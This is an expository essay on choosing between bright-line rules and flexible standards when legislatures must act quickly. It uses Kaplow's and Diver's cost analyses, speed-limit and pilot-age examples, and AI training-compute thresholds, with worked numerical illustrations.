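# Bright-line rules and flexible standards in hurried lawmaking

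## What rules and standards are, and what haste changes

A legislator who has a week to write a law on a fast-changing technology, such as artificial intelligence (AI), has to choose the law's form early. The law could require a company to file a safety report before releasing any AI model that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Or it could require every developer to take reasonable care to prevent serious harm. An inspector with the developer's records can tell whether a model is over the threshold, but nobody can say for certain what reasonable care requires until a regulator or a court has decided some cases.

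A rule, often called a "bright-line rule", is a law whose content lawmakers fix before people act, so a court only has to find the facts afterwards. A standard leaves some of the law's content for officials, judges or juries to settle after people have acted. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) draws the distinction by this difference in timing. A 55 mph speed limit is a rule, and the court only has to determine how fast the car was going. Under a ban on driving at an excessive speed, which is a standard, the court must also decide what speed was excessive on that road that day.

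A rule can be over-inclusive, prohibiting conduct that its purpose gives no reason to prohibit, or under-inclusive, allowing conduct that its purpose gives reason to prohibit. A 60 mph limit meant to prevent crashes can be both. It is over-inclusive when a careful driver breaks it by doing 65 on an empty road, endangering nobody, and under-inclusive when a careless driver obeys it by doing 60 in fog and may kill someone. Both errors arise because the limit uses speed as a proxy, a measurable feature that stands in for danger, and speed is a poor measure of danger in fog and on empty roads.

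Whether a rule makes these errors depends on its purpose. In January 1974, the US Congress pushed the states towards a 55 mph limit through the *Emergency Highway Energy Conservation Act* (1974), whose stated aim was to save fuel during a shortage. A careful driver at 65 mph burns about as much petrol as a reckless one, so it made sense for a fuel-saving law to cover both. As a safety law, the same limit was over-inclusive because it also caught careful drivers.

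A standard can penalize careless drivers without penalizing careful ones, if whoever applies it judges well. Montana set such a standard in *Speed restrictions* (1997), which required a speed "no greater than is reasonable and proper under the conditions" and listed factors to consider, including traffic, brakes, vehicle weight and road width. On a Sunday morning in March 1996, a patrol officer followed Rudy Stanko's nearly new Camaro for about eight miles along a dry, almost empty highway, clocked it at a steady 85 mph and wrote a ticket. Two successive juries convicted Stanko.

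The Montana Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998). The officer had called 85 mph unreasonable but had offered no speed that would have been reasonable. When the judges asked the state's attorney general, he could not give a number either, and he agreed that the 190 or so officers on the road had no specific guidelines. The court struck down the speed clause as unconstitutionally vague. By the following year, the code's *Speed restrictions* (1999) set fixed limits of 75 mph on interstates outside larger towns and, on most other roads, 70 by day and 65 by night. The judgment concerned only criminal punishment for speed alone. The court said that the state could still prosecute people for careless or reckless driving, offences that are also defined by standards.

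### Three laws for ageing pilots

Most laws fall somewhere between a single number and a general duty. Montana's new speed limits varied with daylight and type of road, so they matched the danger slightly better than a single limit would, but drivers had slightly more to remember. In *Rules, Standards, and Such*, Kevin Clermont (2020) finds the boundary between rules and standards vague. Scholars don't agree on what the scale measures or where on it a rule becomes a standard. Clermont's own, sharper test classes a law made up of yes-or-no conditions as a rule, and a law that asks someone to judge matters of degree as a standard. By that test, "more than 10^26 operations" is a rule even if lawmakers chose the number badly. Listing more factors under "reasonable care" does not turn it into a rule.

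The legal scholar Colin Diver, in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, worked through the trade-offs in 1983 with an example from aviation. A lawmaker wants airline pilots to retire once the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of finding and training replacements. Diver wrote the law three ways:

- No one may pilot a commercial airliner after turning 60.
- No one may pilot a commercial airliner who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident.
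- No one may pilot a commercial airliner who falls into any of the categories in a set of tables, which combine age, experience, hours flown, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements.

Diver compared them on three qualities. A law is transparent if its words have a settled meaning for the people it addresses, accessible if they can apply it without undue effort, and congruent if it produces the results the policymaker wanted. The age limit is transparent and accessible, but it grounds many fit pilots and may leave some unfit ones flying. The ban on unreasonable risk seems congruent, but two examiners can read it differently, and a conscientious one may need to make as many inquiries as the tables require. The tables are objective and may be accurate, but they are laborious to use. Because they are still a rule despite their complexity, Kaplow treats how simple or complex a law is as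 a separate question from when lawmakers give it content.

The choice of wording also shifts the balance between a law's promulgation costs (working out and enacting its content beforehand) and its application costs (learning what it requires and enforcing it). An age limit takes very little effort to apply, though Diver warned that arbitrary lines attract constant requests for exceptions, and that handling them can use up much of the effort saved.

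The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set the age limit for pilots at 60 in 1959. It conceded that its data could not single out a particular age as the point of danger, but it had no better predictor. In 1981 an expert panel reported to Congress that there was still no convincing medical evidence for 60 or any other age. The panel advised keeping the limit anyway, because no available test predicted a pilot's loss of function well enough to replace it. By then 500 to 1,000 pilots were reaching 60 each year, and training a replacement cost an estimated $250,000. Diver narrowly favored keeping the number because it saved the expense of deciding cases one by one. Two decades had produced no better line, so not every arbitrary number can be blamed on haste.

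When the number did change, Congress moved quickly. House members took the change out of a stalled aviation bill and made it a separate bill within about 48 hours, according to AIN's *New legislation lets older pilots fly longer* (2007), and the House passed it 390–0. The new limit of 65 took effect on December 13, 2007, as the FAA (2009) noted when it brought its own regulations into line. Those 48 hours make writing a rule look faster than it is, because the text already existed and a similar international limit had been in force in most countries for a year.

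### Exceptions and delegation

A lawmaker who wants the clarity of a number but dislikes its errors can write a presumptive rule, which decides the case unless someone shows good reason for an exception. The exception is then hard to word. Diver tried to write one that would let fit pilots in their sixties keep flying, and found a problem with each version. "Reasonably healthy" is vague again, a test of strength and running speed is clear but measures the wrong thing, and a full medical schedule is as laborious as the tables. The real age limit was formally presumptive, since the statute let the head of the FAA grant exemptions in the public interest. But when Diver wrote, the agency had denied every petition without a hearing, and the courts had upheld it each time. How firm a presumptive rule is therefore depends heavily on the official who decides the requests.

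A legislature can also delegate, which means giving an agency or official the power to fill in or change a law's content. The age limit began this way. In 1958 Congress enacted something close to a standard when it told the FAA to make reasonable rules on pilots' periods of service in the interest of safety, and the agency then made a rule with a fixed age.

An agency may also leave the wording open. For years the Comptroller of the Currency, who licenses national banks in the United States, published little more than a list of five factors and seldom explained a decision. A 1980 revision removed some of the few fixed tests, replacing a minimum capital of $1,000,000 with "sufficient" capital. Diver thought this defensible because a bank's prospects depend on many local conditions and the office handled only about 120 applications a year. Delegation saves a hurried legislator time and leaves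 the agency to choose between a rule and a standard.

### What a deadline removes

Hurried lawmaking is lawmaking under a deadline, usually set by a crisis, that cuts short the normal gathering of evidence and debate. In ordinary times, a legislature holds hearings, collects estimates of a bill's effects, consults the people the bill would bind, and has specialists test the text against awkward cases. In the European Union, an agreement between the institutions, which the European Ombudsman quotes, commits the European Commission to assess the impact of proposals it expects to have significant economic, environmental or social effects, and to consult as widely as possible while doing so.

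The European Ombudsman (2025) said in a recommendation that the Commission had left out steps such as impact assessments and public consultations when preparing three sets of proposals it treated as urgent, on companies' sustainability duties, farm policy and migrant smuggling. Together, the failings amounted to maladministration, according to the office's announcement, *Ombudsman finds maladministration in how Commission prepared urgent legislative proposals*. The Commission also shortened its internal consultation on the sustainability package. Its departments normally get ten days to comment on a draft, or 48 hours on a fast track, but this time they had less than 24 hours, between a Friday night and a Saturday night, as ESG Today reported in *EU Watchdog Says Commission Failed to Follow Procedures in Cutting Sustainability Reporting*.

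The British Parliament has had similar trouble. The Constitution Committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber, argued that governments should fast-track bills only in exceptional circumstances, according to UK Parliament's *Constitution Committee sets out fast-track legislation proposals* (2009). It had examined anti-terrorism laws and the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991, among others. The committee now asks ministers who want to skip the usual scrutiny to answer 14 questions. But one of its members, Baroness Laing, complained in a debate published on the site Parallel Parliament that the government had left two unanswered.

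Sometimes only the scrutiny of a bill is hurried. When the government fast-tracked a bill on data retention and surveillance powers, the committee objected that ministers had taken longer to prepare it than they gave Parliament to consider it. The civil-liberties group Statewatch published the committee's objection.

Skipping steps affects rules and standards differently. An impact assessment would tell a legislature how many harmless cases a proposed number catches and how many dangerous ones it misses. Without one, members vote on the number without knowing either. In a consultation, engineers or doctors could explain what "reasonable care" already means in their trade. Without one, litigants may be the first to give the phrase content. The need for a majority also affects the choice between the two forms. Diver observed that agreement is harder to reach in a body with many members and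 divergent values, and expected such bodies to favour open wording, which lets them agree on less. A deadline should strengthen that tendency. A number already in use elsewhere weakens it, because members can adopt the number without reopening the argument that produced it.

A legislature in a hurry can still copy existing text, delegate, or add a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. The U.S. Congress set its 1974 speed-limit provision to lapse by June 30, 1975, or sooner if the President declared the shortage over. A legislature can also plan to review a law after enactment. According to UK Parliament's *Lords urge post-legislative scrutiny of EU future relationship bill*, a Lords committee recommended such a review for the bill to carry out Britain's trade agreement with the European Union because it had seen the bill less than 24 hours before it reached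 the House.

### Training compute as a legal line

The number in the legislator's first draft needs some explanation. An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot consists of billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Developers train it by running text or other data through it and changing the parameters a little at a time so that its predictions improve. All of this is arithmetic, and engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of them a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations that go into training a model. (The similar-looking FLOPS, operations per second, measures the speed of a computer.)

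For the most common kind of language model, engineers estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. By this estimate, training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), and training it on 35 trillion takes 1.05 × 10^26. Twenty thousand chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would need about 145 days to perform 10^26.

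A compute threshold is a fixed amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. Most current statutes use one to define a frontier model, a term for one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. A threshold appeals to a hurried drafter because a developer can work out in advance which side of the line a model will fall on, and an official can check the answer without deciding what counts as dangerous. But compute, like speed, is only a proxy for danger. The two models in the worked example differ by a sixth in their training data and probably very little in the danger they pose, yet a threshold of 10^26 would apply to only one of them. A smaller model with better data or training methods could be more capable than either and still stay below the line. A model larger than both that only forecast the weather could cross it, if the statute did not confine itself to general-purpose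 models.

A government might have to legislate on AI quickly because developers can release several new models while a bill is in committee, and because a serious accident could bring demands for a law within days. It might also need to act before a developer publishes a model's parameters for anyone to download, since no later law can recall the copies. A legislature that sits for only part of the year may have to act before it adjourns or wait for the next session. These reasons don't by themselves make a particular bill urgent, and ministers have sometimes claimed urgency when they had plenty of time.

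### Kinds of evidence

A fixed rule is easy to copy, explain and enforce, but it wrongly catches some cases and misses others. How far the ease makes up for those errors is largely a question of fact, and no single kind of evidence settles it. Economic models can identify the conditions under which a rule or a standard costs less, but someone has to supply the cost figures. Legal scholars have argued at length about emergencies, but mostly about how officials should apply law during one rather than how legislators should draft it. Experiments and field data can isolate how a change of wording affects people's behaviour, but they seldom study large companies with lawyers. Statutes and treaties concluded in a rush show what lawmakers did under real deadlines and what followed, but not what would have happened had they chosen the other form. The AI laws made since 2023 come closest to the legislator's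 problem, but they have had the least time to produce results.

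## Kaplow's cost analysis when the legislature is short of time

When a legislature writes a rule, it works out once what the law requires. If it writes a standard, people do part of that work each time they ask a lawyer whether a plan is legal, and a court does part of it each time a case comes to trial. In 1992 Kaplow compared the two forms by adding up the cost of this work, whoever does it.

Ehrlich and Posner had already analysed how a law's form affects legal costs and behaviour in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974), and Diver based a list of costs loosely on theirs. Kaplow credited both works in *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997), a shorter restatement of his analysis.

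### From enactment to enforcement

Kaplow's example in the restatement is a law against releasing hazardous substances into the water supply. The legislature can write a rule that lists the banned substances, which means paying for studies of which ones are dangerous and in what amounts. Or it can write a standard that bans the release of "hazardous substances" and pay for no studies yet, so the rule costs more to enact.

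A factory manager with a drum of solvent then has to decide whether to pour it away, and can either pay for legal advice or guess. If the law lists the hazardous substances, advice is cheap because the adviser only has to look up the solvent. If it doesn't, the adviser has to predict whether a court would call the solvent hazardous, perhaps after commissioning tests. The managers who pay for advice are mostly those whose decision depends on it. One who would gain little from pouring the solvent away may store it without asking, and one who would gain a great deal may pour it away and take the risk.

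Enforcement comes last. If an inspector catches the manager, the court checks whether the solvent is on the law's list. If the law has no list, the court must decide whether the solvent is hazardous, probably after hearing experts from both sides.

A rule and a standard are easiest to compare if the court would call hazardous exactly the substances that the legislature would have listed. The two then differ only in who works out which substances are hazardous, when, and how many times. The result of the comparison depends on whether people get legal advice.

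If nobody takes advice under either form, a list changes nobody's behaviour and saves money only in court. Eric Posner's *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms* restates the test for this case. The legislature compares the one-time cost of writing the rule with the cost of judicial enforcement multiplied by the number of accidents it expects. When accidents are rare and courts assess them efficiently, the research isn't worth its cost.

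If everybody takes advice under both forms, the rule saves money on advice as well as in court. It is then the cheaper form when

P < nA + mE

where P is the extra cost of promulgating the rule instead of the standard, n is the number of advised decisions, A is what the rule saves on each of them, m is the number of enforcement cases, and E is what the rule saves on each case.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that the rule costs $5 million more to draft than the standard. It cuts the cost of advice from $25,000 to $5,000 per decision and saves $200,000 on each enforcement case. If people make ten advised decisions a year and officials bring one case, the rule saves $400,000 a year and recovers the extra drafting cost in 12.5 years. If people make 1,000 advised decisions a year and officials bring 20 cases, it saves $24 million a year and recovers the cost in about two and a half months.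 If nobody takes advice, the rule saves money only on enforcement cases, and recovering the cost takes 25 years with one case a year or 15 months with 20.

In the remaining case, people would pay to look up the law in a list but not for a prediction. The rule then raises their legal bills from nothing to $5,000 a decision, but they benefit by making better decisions. Suppose knowing the law is worth $15,000 to a manager because it would prevent either a fine or a needlessly cancelled job. The manager will pay $5,000 to look up the answer but not $25,000 for a prediction, so the rule leaves the manager $10,000 better off. For anyone who takes advice only under the rule, the gain is between zero and $20,000, so a legislature that credited the full $20,000 to every decision would overestimate the rule's benefit.

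The manager's gain equals society's gain only if the manager's stakes match the harm the solvent could do. Kaplow found that they match in the simplest setting, where polluters pay for all the harm they cause and courts make no predictable errors. In other settings, people may spend too much or too little on learning the law.

The people and businesses covered by a law differ in how much effort they would make to learn what it requires. A chemical company may have lawyers who would answer the question under either a rule or a standard. A dry cleaner might consult a list but never hire an expert, and someone clearing out a garage might do neither. Eric Posner pointed out that a legislature would need to know how large each group is and how much each would gain.

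### The frequency test

Kaplow's main conclusion was that rules tend to be better when people often face the same question, and standards when circumstances vary so much that any one situation is rare. The state should specify in advance how to dispose of dry-cleaning and car fluids, because otherwise thousands of small businesses would each have to work out how to do it. A standard tends to be better for a chemical that hardly anyone uses, because most of the situations a drafter could provide for may never arise.

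Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, described the costs of rules as front-loaded and those of standards as back-loaded, and argued that clear rules also encourage settlement. In the usual economic model of litigation, two sides go to trial when the plaintiff expects to win more than the defendant expects to lose. A clear rule brings their predictions closer together, and each additional settlement saves the public the whole cost of a trial instead of part of it.

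A little evidence suggests that officials respond to frequency as the test recommends. Diver studied how four US agencies set civil penalties and found that the one with the most cases, the Mine Safety and Health Administration, had the clearest penalty standard. But four agencies are too few to show much, and agencies with heavy caseloads may write clear rules mainly to save their own time.

Court records are a poor guide to how often a law applies. A great many people may follow a rule at almost no cost and never appear before a judge, and Kaplow includes all their decisions when he considers frequency. Negligence suits are common, but some arise from events so unusual that nobody could usefully have written a rule for them beforehand.

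The example's 12.5-year estimate makes the rule look better than it is, for two reasons. First, it leaves out interest, which matters because the legislature spends the $5 million at once and the savings arrive slowly. At 5% a year, repayment takes about 20 years, and above 8% the savings never cover the initial cost. Second, the estimate assumes that the standard stays equally uncertain throughout, though courts gradually settle what it means. Once a court has held that a solvent is hazardous and later courts follow the decision, the standard has partly become a rule. If that happened after three years, the original rule would have saved only $1.2 million.

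Kaplow was still sceptical about leaving courts to settle the details through precedent. Until a court rules, people have no guidance, and the court may know little more than the legislature did. Lawmakers would usually learn more from a study commissioned at the outset than from a single lawsuit, which provides only one example.

A rule can also save little on advice. Korobkin gave the example of a manufacturer that wants to send a by-product to a landfill near houses. If the law permits "reasonable" disposal, the manufacturer may have to study the health risks, the neighbourhood and the alternatives. But if the law only requires following industry practice, the manufacturer already knows what to do, and learning a complicated rule would probably cost more. A standard based on industry practice would help less in a new industry, which may have no settled practice.

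### Adding a deadline

In the formula, P is an amount of money, and a legislature with more money can commission more studies. But if it has only one week left, it can't buy a study that takes a year. It can either take its experts off other bills, which raises the real cost of the rule, or write the rule without the study, which makes the rule worse.

A higher cost matters less when many people will use the rule. If haste doubled P to $10 million, the large group in the example would still repay it in five months, but the small group would need 25 years instead of 12.5.

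Diver divided the cost of making a rule into the cost of gathering information and the cost of reaching agreement. Haste can raise both, since members have less time to gather information and to bargain over an exact line. Diver added that a large assembly is especially drawn to open wording when fewer people will fill in the details later, as when it hands the question to a small agency.

Kaplow wrote only that rules typically cost more to make than standards. A legislature can copy a rule at little cost if someone elsewhere has already worked it out. If copying cuts the extra drafting cost from $5 million to $200,000, then with ten decisions and one case a year, the rule repays that cost in six months instead of 12.5 years. With 1,000 decisions and 20 cases a year, it takes about three days.

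This could apply to many statutes. Eric Posner observed that legislatures generally imitate earlier law, by codifying what courts or customs have already established or by adapting older statutes, some of them foreign. Posner meant this as a criticism of Kaplow, because a legislature that imitates is not doing Kaplow's calculation. But the observation also suggests that rules that take a lot of work to design from scratch may be less common, and that a legislature under a deadline will often be able to find a fixed rule to adopt. When Congress raised the age limit for airline pilots to 65 in 2007, it used a number that most other countries already had.

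Legislatures can copy standards too. A phrase like "reasonable care" takes little effort to write anyway, so the benefit of copying it is the court decisions that already interpret it. Kaplow treated a law as rule-like if people already know what it requires, whatever its wording. A standard that courts have interpreted for a century may therefore give substantial advance guidance, but decisions about carts and boilers will give less guidance to a developer deciding how to test an AI model.

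A legislature that copies a rule saves the work of drafting one, but if the first legislature guessed its number under a deadline, the second adopts the same guess. That is a reason to ask how carefully anyone chose the 10^26 figure before it passed from one AI law to another. Even a carefully chosen rule can be wrong for its new setting. If a state with mountain roads copies a speed limit designed for straight desert highways, it saves drafting work, but that saving does nothing to reduce accidents.

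### The cost of a badly placed line

So far the example has included only the work of making and applying the law. A line in the wrong place also causes losses each year by stopping harmless projects or letting harmful ones go ahead. Let L be the yearly loss from errors the rule makes beyond those a standard would have made. If n and m are now yearly figures, the rule takes P ÷ (nA + mE − L) years to repay its cost. If L equals or exceeds the yearly saving, nA + mE, the rule never repays it. The times below use the same invented figures as before.

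| | 10 decisions and 1 case a year | 1,000 decisions and 20 cases a year |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly saving before errors | $400,000 | $24 million |
| New rule ($5 million), no loss | 12.5 years | about 2.5 months |
| Copied rule ($200,000), no loss | 6 months | about 3 days |
| New rule, $300,000 yearly loss | 50 years | about 2.5 months |
| Copied rule, $300,000 yearly loss | 2 years | about 3 days |
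| Either rule, $400,000 yearly loss | never | about 2.5 months or 3 days |

The large group looks almost unaffected by a bad line mostly because the table gives both groups the same total loss. A line that affects a hundred times as many decisions will usually do more damage. Suppose the line causes an average loss of $30,000 per decision. The small group loses $300,000 a year and still comes out $100,000 ahead. The large group loses $30 million a year against a saving of $24 million, so the rule leaves it $6 million a year worse off for as long as it lasts, even if the legislature spent nothing on drafting it.

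In general, the rule can be worthwhile only if the average loss per decision is less than A plus E multiplied by the number of court cases per decision. That limit is $40,000 for the small group and $24,000 for the large one, which has fewer court cases per decision. More decisions make the drafting cost matter less, but they don't help a rule that does more harm than good each time someone applies it. Kaplow also argued that the more often people will use a law, the more care is worth putting into writing it. A hurried legislature doesn't have time for that care, so high frequency gives it a good reason to copy a carefully made rule but a much weaker reason to invent one.

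L can also be negative, because standards produce errors of their own. A court's judgment affects people's conduct only as far as they could predict it, however carefully the court weighs the facts afterwards. Under a vague law, some people give up harmless plans out of caution, and others go ahead with harmful ones because punishment seems unlikely. People may therefore behave better under a clear rule that draws the line in slightly the wrong place than under a wise standard whose application nobody can predict.

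Eric Posner mainly objected that a legislature can't make these calculations. It would need to know the chance of an accident with and without legal advice, the likely harm, the price of advice and the cost of a trial, among other things. If it held hearings wide enough to learn all this, it would also learn enough to write the rule, and would never have a reason to enact a standard. If it held narrower hearings, it would first have to decide whether they were worth holding, and before that how to decide, and so on without end. Posner accepted that a model can be useful to draw attention to things nobody can measure exactly, but doubted that this defence works when the purpose of the choice is to save lawmakers effort.

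The objection seems too strong for n and m. A legislator can find out roughly how many dry cleaners a state has without learning any chemistry, and rough counts would be enough in the example, where one group recovers the cost of its rule 60 times as fast as the other. The objection is harder to answer for L, because estimating the loss from a misplaced line requires some idea of where the line belongs, and a legislature that had such an idea could move the line. Haste makes this loss both larger and harder to estimate.

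### Complexity and timing

Kaplow thought that critics of bright-line rules confuse how simple a law is with when its content is settled when they make their usual complaint, that the rules are crude. A rule is over-inclusive or under-inclusive because it draws too few distinctions, and lawmakers can draw a great many even when they settle a law's content in advance. Tax codes are rules, and they take account of far more circumstances than a jury would if asked how much tax a person ought to pay. Standards can also be crude in practice. In an ordinary negligence case over a modest sum, nobody commissions a series of expert studies, and the court does not spend weeks considering every factor that might be relevant.

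A speed law can be a rule or a standard, and either can be simple or complex. A single limit of 60 mph is a simple rule. A schedule of limits for fog, ice, traffic and type of road is a complex rule, and it would avoid many of the single limit's mistakes. A ban on excessive speed is a complex standard if the court looks closely at the road and the car, but a simple one if the local magistrate convicts everybody who was doing more than 80. That magistrate makes the same mistakes a fixed limit of 80 would produce, and drivers from out of town don't know the number. People who call rules crude and standards subtle are probably comparing simple rules with complex standards.

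This holds logically under a deadline too, but it is less useful in practice, because a complex rule requires knowledge of many different situations that a hurried legislature has had no time to acquire. Unless it can copy a complex rule from somewhere, it must choose between a simple rule now and a standard that others will fill in later. Any content it gives the law now will nearly always be simple. A critic who expects its rule to be over-inclusive will therefore usually be right, even if Kaplow would attribute the problem to the lack of study rather than to the use of a rule.

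A hurried rule can also be wrong because lawmakers didn't know enough when they wrote it, and extra detail would not fix that. Suppose a legislature sets a compute threshold at 10^26 operations when a careful study would have put it at 10^25. Had it written a table with 40 categories in the same week, it might have made 40 such mistakes. Whoever settles the content a year or two later may know more, so timing matters in its own right, and Kaplow's separation of timing from complexity doesn't resolve the objection.

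Kaplow's answer to the argument for waiting was that a legislature can revise a rule as it learns more, as legislatures often do with tax codes, and people have some guidance in the meantime. He also argued that later knowledge can come too late to influence conduct. If a court learns in 2030 that a company's practice in 2027 was dangerous, it can order compensation, but it can't change what the company did.

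The second answer is less convincing when the company already knew the risks. AI developers test their own models and may understand the risks of a particular release far better than any legislator does. A duty of reasonable care requires them to act on that knowledge, whereas a numerical limit set without it lets them ignore it as long as they stay within the limit. But to enforce the duty, a court has to establish afterwards what the developer knew. Kaplow discussed cases where people know the details of their own conduct and the state would struggle to learn them, and he reached no general answer. The state may spend money establishing those details in many cases where they would not have changed anyone's behaviour.

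A legislature can also avoid both a hasty rule and years of uncertainty. Kaplow observed that if everybody knows a court will rely on a recent government study of hazardous substances, a standard works almost like a rule that includes the study's findings. So a legislature could pass a standard now and commission the study afterward. People would have no guidance until the study came out, but the work of deciding what the law requires could be done after the deadline.

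### When the law covers only a few firms

If an AI law binds five developers that each release two covered models a year, it governs ten decisions a year, as in the small group. The frequency test seems to favour a standard here, because a new $5 million rule would take 12.5 years to pay for itself. Waiting also costs little. Each month under the standard costs this group about $33,000 in extra advice and court time, so six months spent preparing a better rule would cost about $200,000, compared with $12 million for the large group. On these figures, a legislature regulating a few firms can start with a standard at little cost, while one regulating thousands has much more reason to want a rule at once.

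This result depends heavily on the $20,000 saved per decision, a figure chosen with ordinary businesses in mind. A company about to release a model that was very expensive to train may pay a large legal team to review the decision. If a clear rule saved $500,000 per release, ten releases would save $5 million a year, and the rule would repay its drafting cost in just under a year. The total saving is the number of decisions multiplied by the saving on each, so a few very expensive decisions can matter as much as many cheap ones.

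High stakes also raise the cost of errors, probably by more than they raise legal costs. A firm can spend only so much on lawyers, while a dangerous release could harm many people and a needless delay could cost the developer far more than the legal review. Diver argued that lawmakers should prefer flexible or intricate wording where misclassification is especially costly. This was also part of Diver's explanation for why agencies tend to issue licences under vaguer standards than they use for direct prohibitions. Licensing decisions are relatively few, and each raises a large, complicated question, such as how a new competitor would affect a market. Officials may also have to compare several applicants. Clear tests are more attractive for something like driving licences, where officials make many decisions that each matter little to society.

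Releasing a powerful AI model is more like the entry of a new competitor than like a driving test, so Diver's reasoning supports an open standard for it. But a licence differs from a duty of care because the official decides before the applicant acts. Kaplow noted that in such cases the difference between setting the law's content early and setting it late may disappear, since the applicant gets a definite answer in time to use it. A developer that must take reasonable care, with no one to approve its plans, has to release the model first and may find out years later whether it broke the law.

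The five firms may also wait a long time for a precedent. With one enforcement case a year, or none, courts will be slow to say what reasonable care means, and the standard will stay uncertain for longer than it would in a field with more cases. A regulator could reduce some of this uncertainty by publishing guidance, and with so few firms, it could discuss the draft with each of them. If it does nothing, each firm could spend heavily for many years trying to predict how courts will apply the standard.

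The calculation so far assumes that only the five developers need to know what the law says. If the duty falls on every developer, a university laboratory or a two-person company also has to work out what reasonable care requires of it. With a fixed threshold, almost all of these smaller developers can see at once that the law doesn't apply to them. If there are 1,000 of them and each would otherwise pay for advice once a year, the threshold saves about $20 million a year on advice alone, using the invented figures, and recovers its cost in three months. Under the frequency test, a fixed line can therefore be better for deciding who is covered even when open wording is better for setting out what the few covered firms must do.

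## Models of obsolescence, waiting and evasion

In Kaplow's basic calculation, a rule that suits the regulated activity in year one still suits it in year ten. If firms start using a new solvent, a list of hazardous solvents goes out of date, while a court applying a ban on "hazardous substances" can consider the solvent in the first case that involves it. People therefore usually think standards are easier to keep current. Kaplow replied that the legislature chooses how easily a law can change. It can let an agency revise the list, and the agency can then add the new solvent without waiting for a lawsuit or another statute.

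That power helps only if the agency uses it. The FAA left its retirement age for pilots at 60 for nearly half a century.

### How much detail to write

In 2007 Vincy Fon and Francesco Parisi modelled the choice between rules and standards as a matter of degree, in which the legislator decides how specific to make a law. A more detailed law takes more work to write and less to apply, but social and technological change makes specific provisions obsolete sooner than general ones. The faster the change, the less time a detailed provision has to make up for the extra work of drafting it, so the legislator should write a less specific law.

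A simplified calculation shows that faster obsolescence leaves fewer provisions worth writing. Suppose a provision saves b dollars a year, the interest rate is r, and each year there is a chance d that change makes the provision useless. Its savings are then worth about b ÷ (r + d) today. Take three provisions that cost $2 million each to write and save $1 million, $500,000 and $250,000 a year, with interest at 5%. If d is 5%, their savings are worth $10 million, $5 million and $2.5 million, and the legislature should write all three. If d is 25%, the savings are worth about $3.3 million, $1.7 million and $800,000, and only the first provision is worth writing.

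Kaplow's point about agencies changes this result. Suppose an agency can replace an obsolete provision for $500,000. Even at the faster rate of change, the second provision keeps saving $500,000 a year, and revisions cost an average of $125,000 a year. The provision is therefore worth $7.5 million. Fast change is a good reason to keep detail out of a statute that only the legislature can amend, but a much weaker reason to keep it out of an agency's regulations.

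*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) makes a formal case for adjustable limits. A regulator sets a quota on how far a firm may develop a technology, without knowing what the firm will learn about the technology's harms and benefits. The regulator raises the quota if the knowledge to be gained seems worth the risk, and lowers it if safety looks more doubtful. In the model, adjusting the quota as the regulator's beliefs change gives the best worst-case guarantee. The firm always has a definite limit, but the regulator has to keep updating it.

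### Waiting for better information

A legislature can also put off writing the law. Parisi, Fon and Ghei (2001), in *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking*, compared enacting a law to investing in a productive asset. The legislature can't recover its lawmaking costs if the law turns out badly, it is unsure what benefits the law will bring, and it can choose when to act. By enacting the law now, it gives up the option of acting later with better information. Fagan and Khan, in *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules*, write that this model favours delay when lawmaking costs are sunk, the legal environment is becoming more certain, the law's value is growing, and its short-term benefits are small.

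Suppose, again with invented figures, that a rule costs $5 million to enact, whether this year or next. There is an even chance that the technology will develop in a way that suits the rule's line, in which case the rule will be worth $12 million from the second year on. Otherwise the line will be in the wrong place and the rule will do $6 million of damage. The legislature will know by next year which way the technology has developed.

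If the legislature waits, it will pay the $5 million only for a well-placed line, so waiting is worth half of $7 million, or $3.5 million. If it acts now, it pays the $5 million either way and has an even chance of gaining $12 million or losing $6 million, for an average loss of $2 million. Acting now also prevents any harm that would have occurred in the first year, so it is the better choice only if that harm exceeds $5.5 million.

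A one-year sunset clause lowers that figure, because the legislature can then keep a well-placed line and let a misplaced one go.

| Harm prevented in the first year | Wait a year | Permanent rule now | Rule now, with a one-year sunset |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $3.5 million | –$1 million | $2 million |
| $4 million | $3.5 million | $2 million | $5 million |
| $7 million | $3.5 million | $5 million | $8 million |

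Obidzinski and Deffains (2006), in *Real Options Theory for Law Makers*, found that waiting is worth more when the law is more precise. Obidzinski (2009), in an article with the same title, concluded that the less precise the law, the shorter the delay should be. In the example, if a duty of reasonable care were worth $4 million however the technology developed, next year's news would not change the decision to enact it, so the legislature would gain nothing by waiting. A legislature that has to act today therefore has some reason to write less precisely.

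The example also assumes that the answer arrives by next year whatever anyone does. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) separates what people learn as time passes from what they learn by scaling a technology up. If the dangers appear only in wide use, a government that freezes the technology to study it may learn very little, while one that allows wide use may discover the dangers too late to reverse them. Lawmakers can also learn from enacting a law, and Parisi and colleagues extended their model to allow for this. A law that requires safety reports, for instance, would give the legislature information it could not get by waiting.

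In Fagan and Khan's own model, a crisis may arrive before the law, and people prepare for the law they expect. If the government announces that it will soon build a sea wall, residents may stay and repair their houses, which makes the wall more valuable. If the wall is many years off, they may move away. The best date for the law is therefore earlier than it would be if people didn't respond. But a government that builds too early may build a wall that is too low or that nobody needs.

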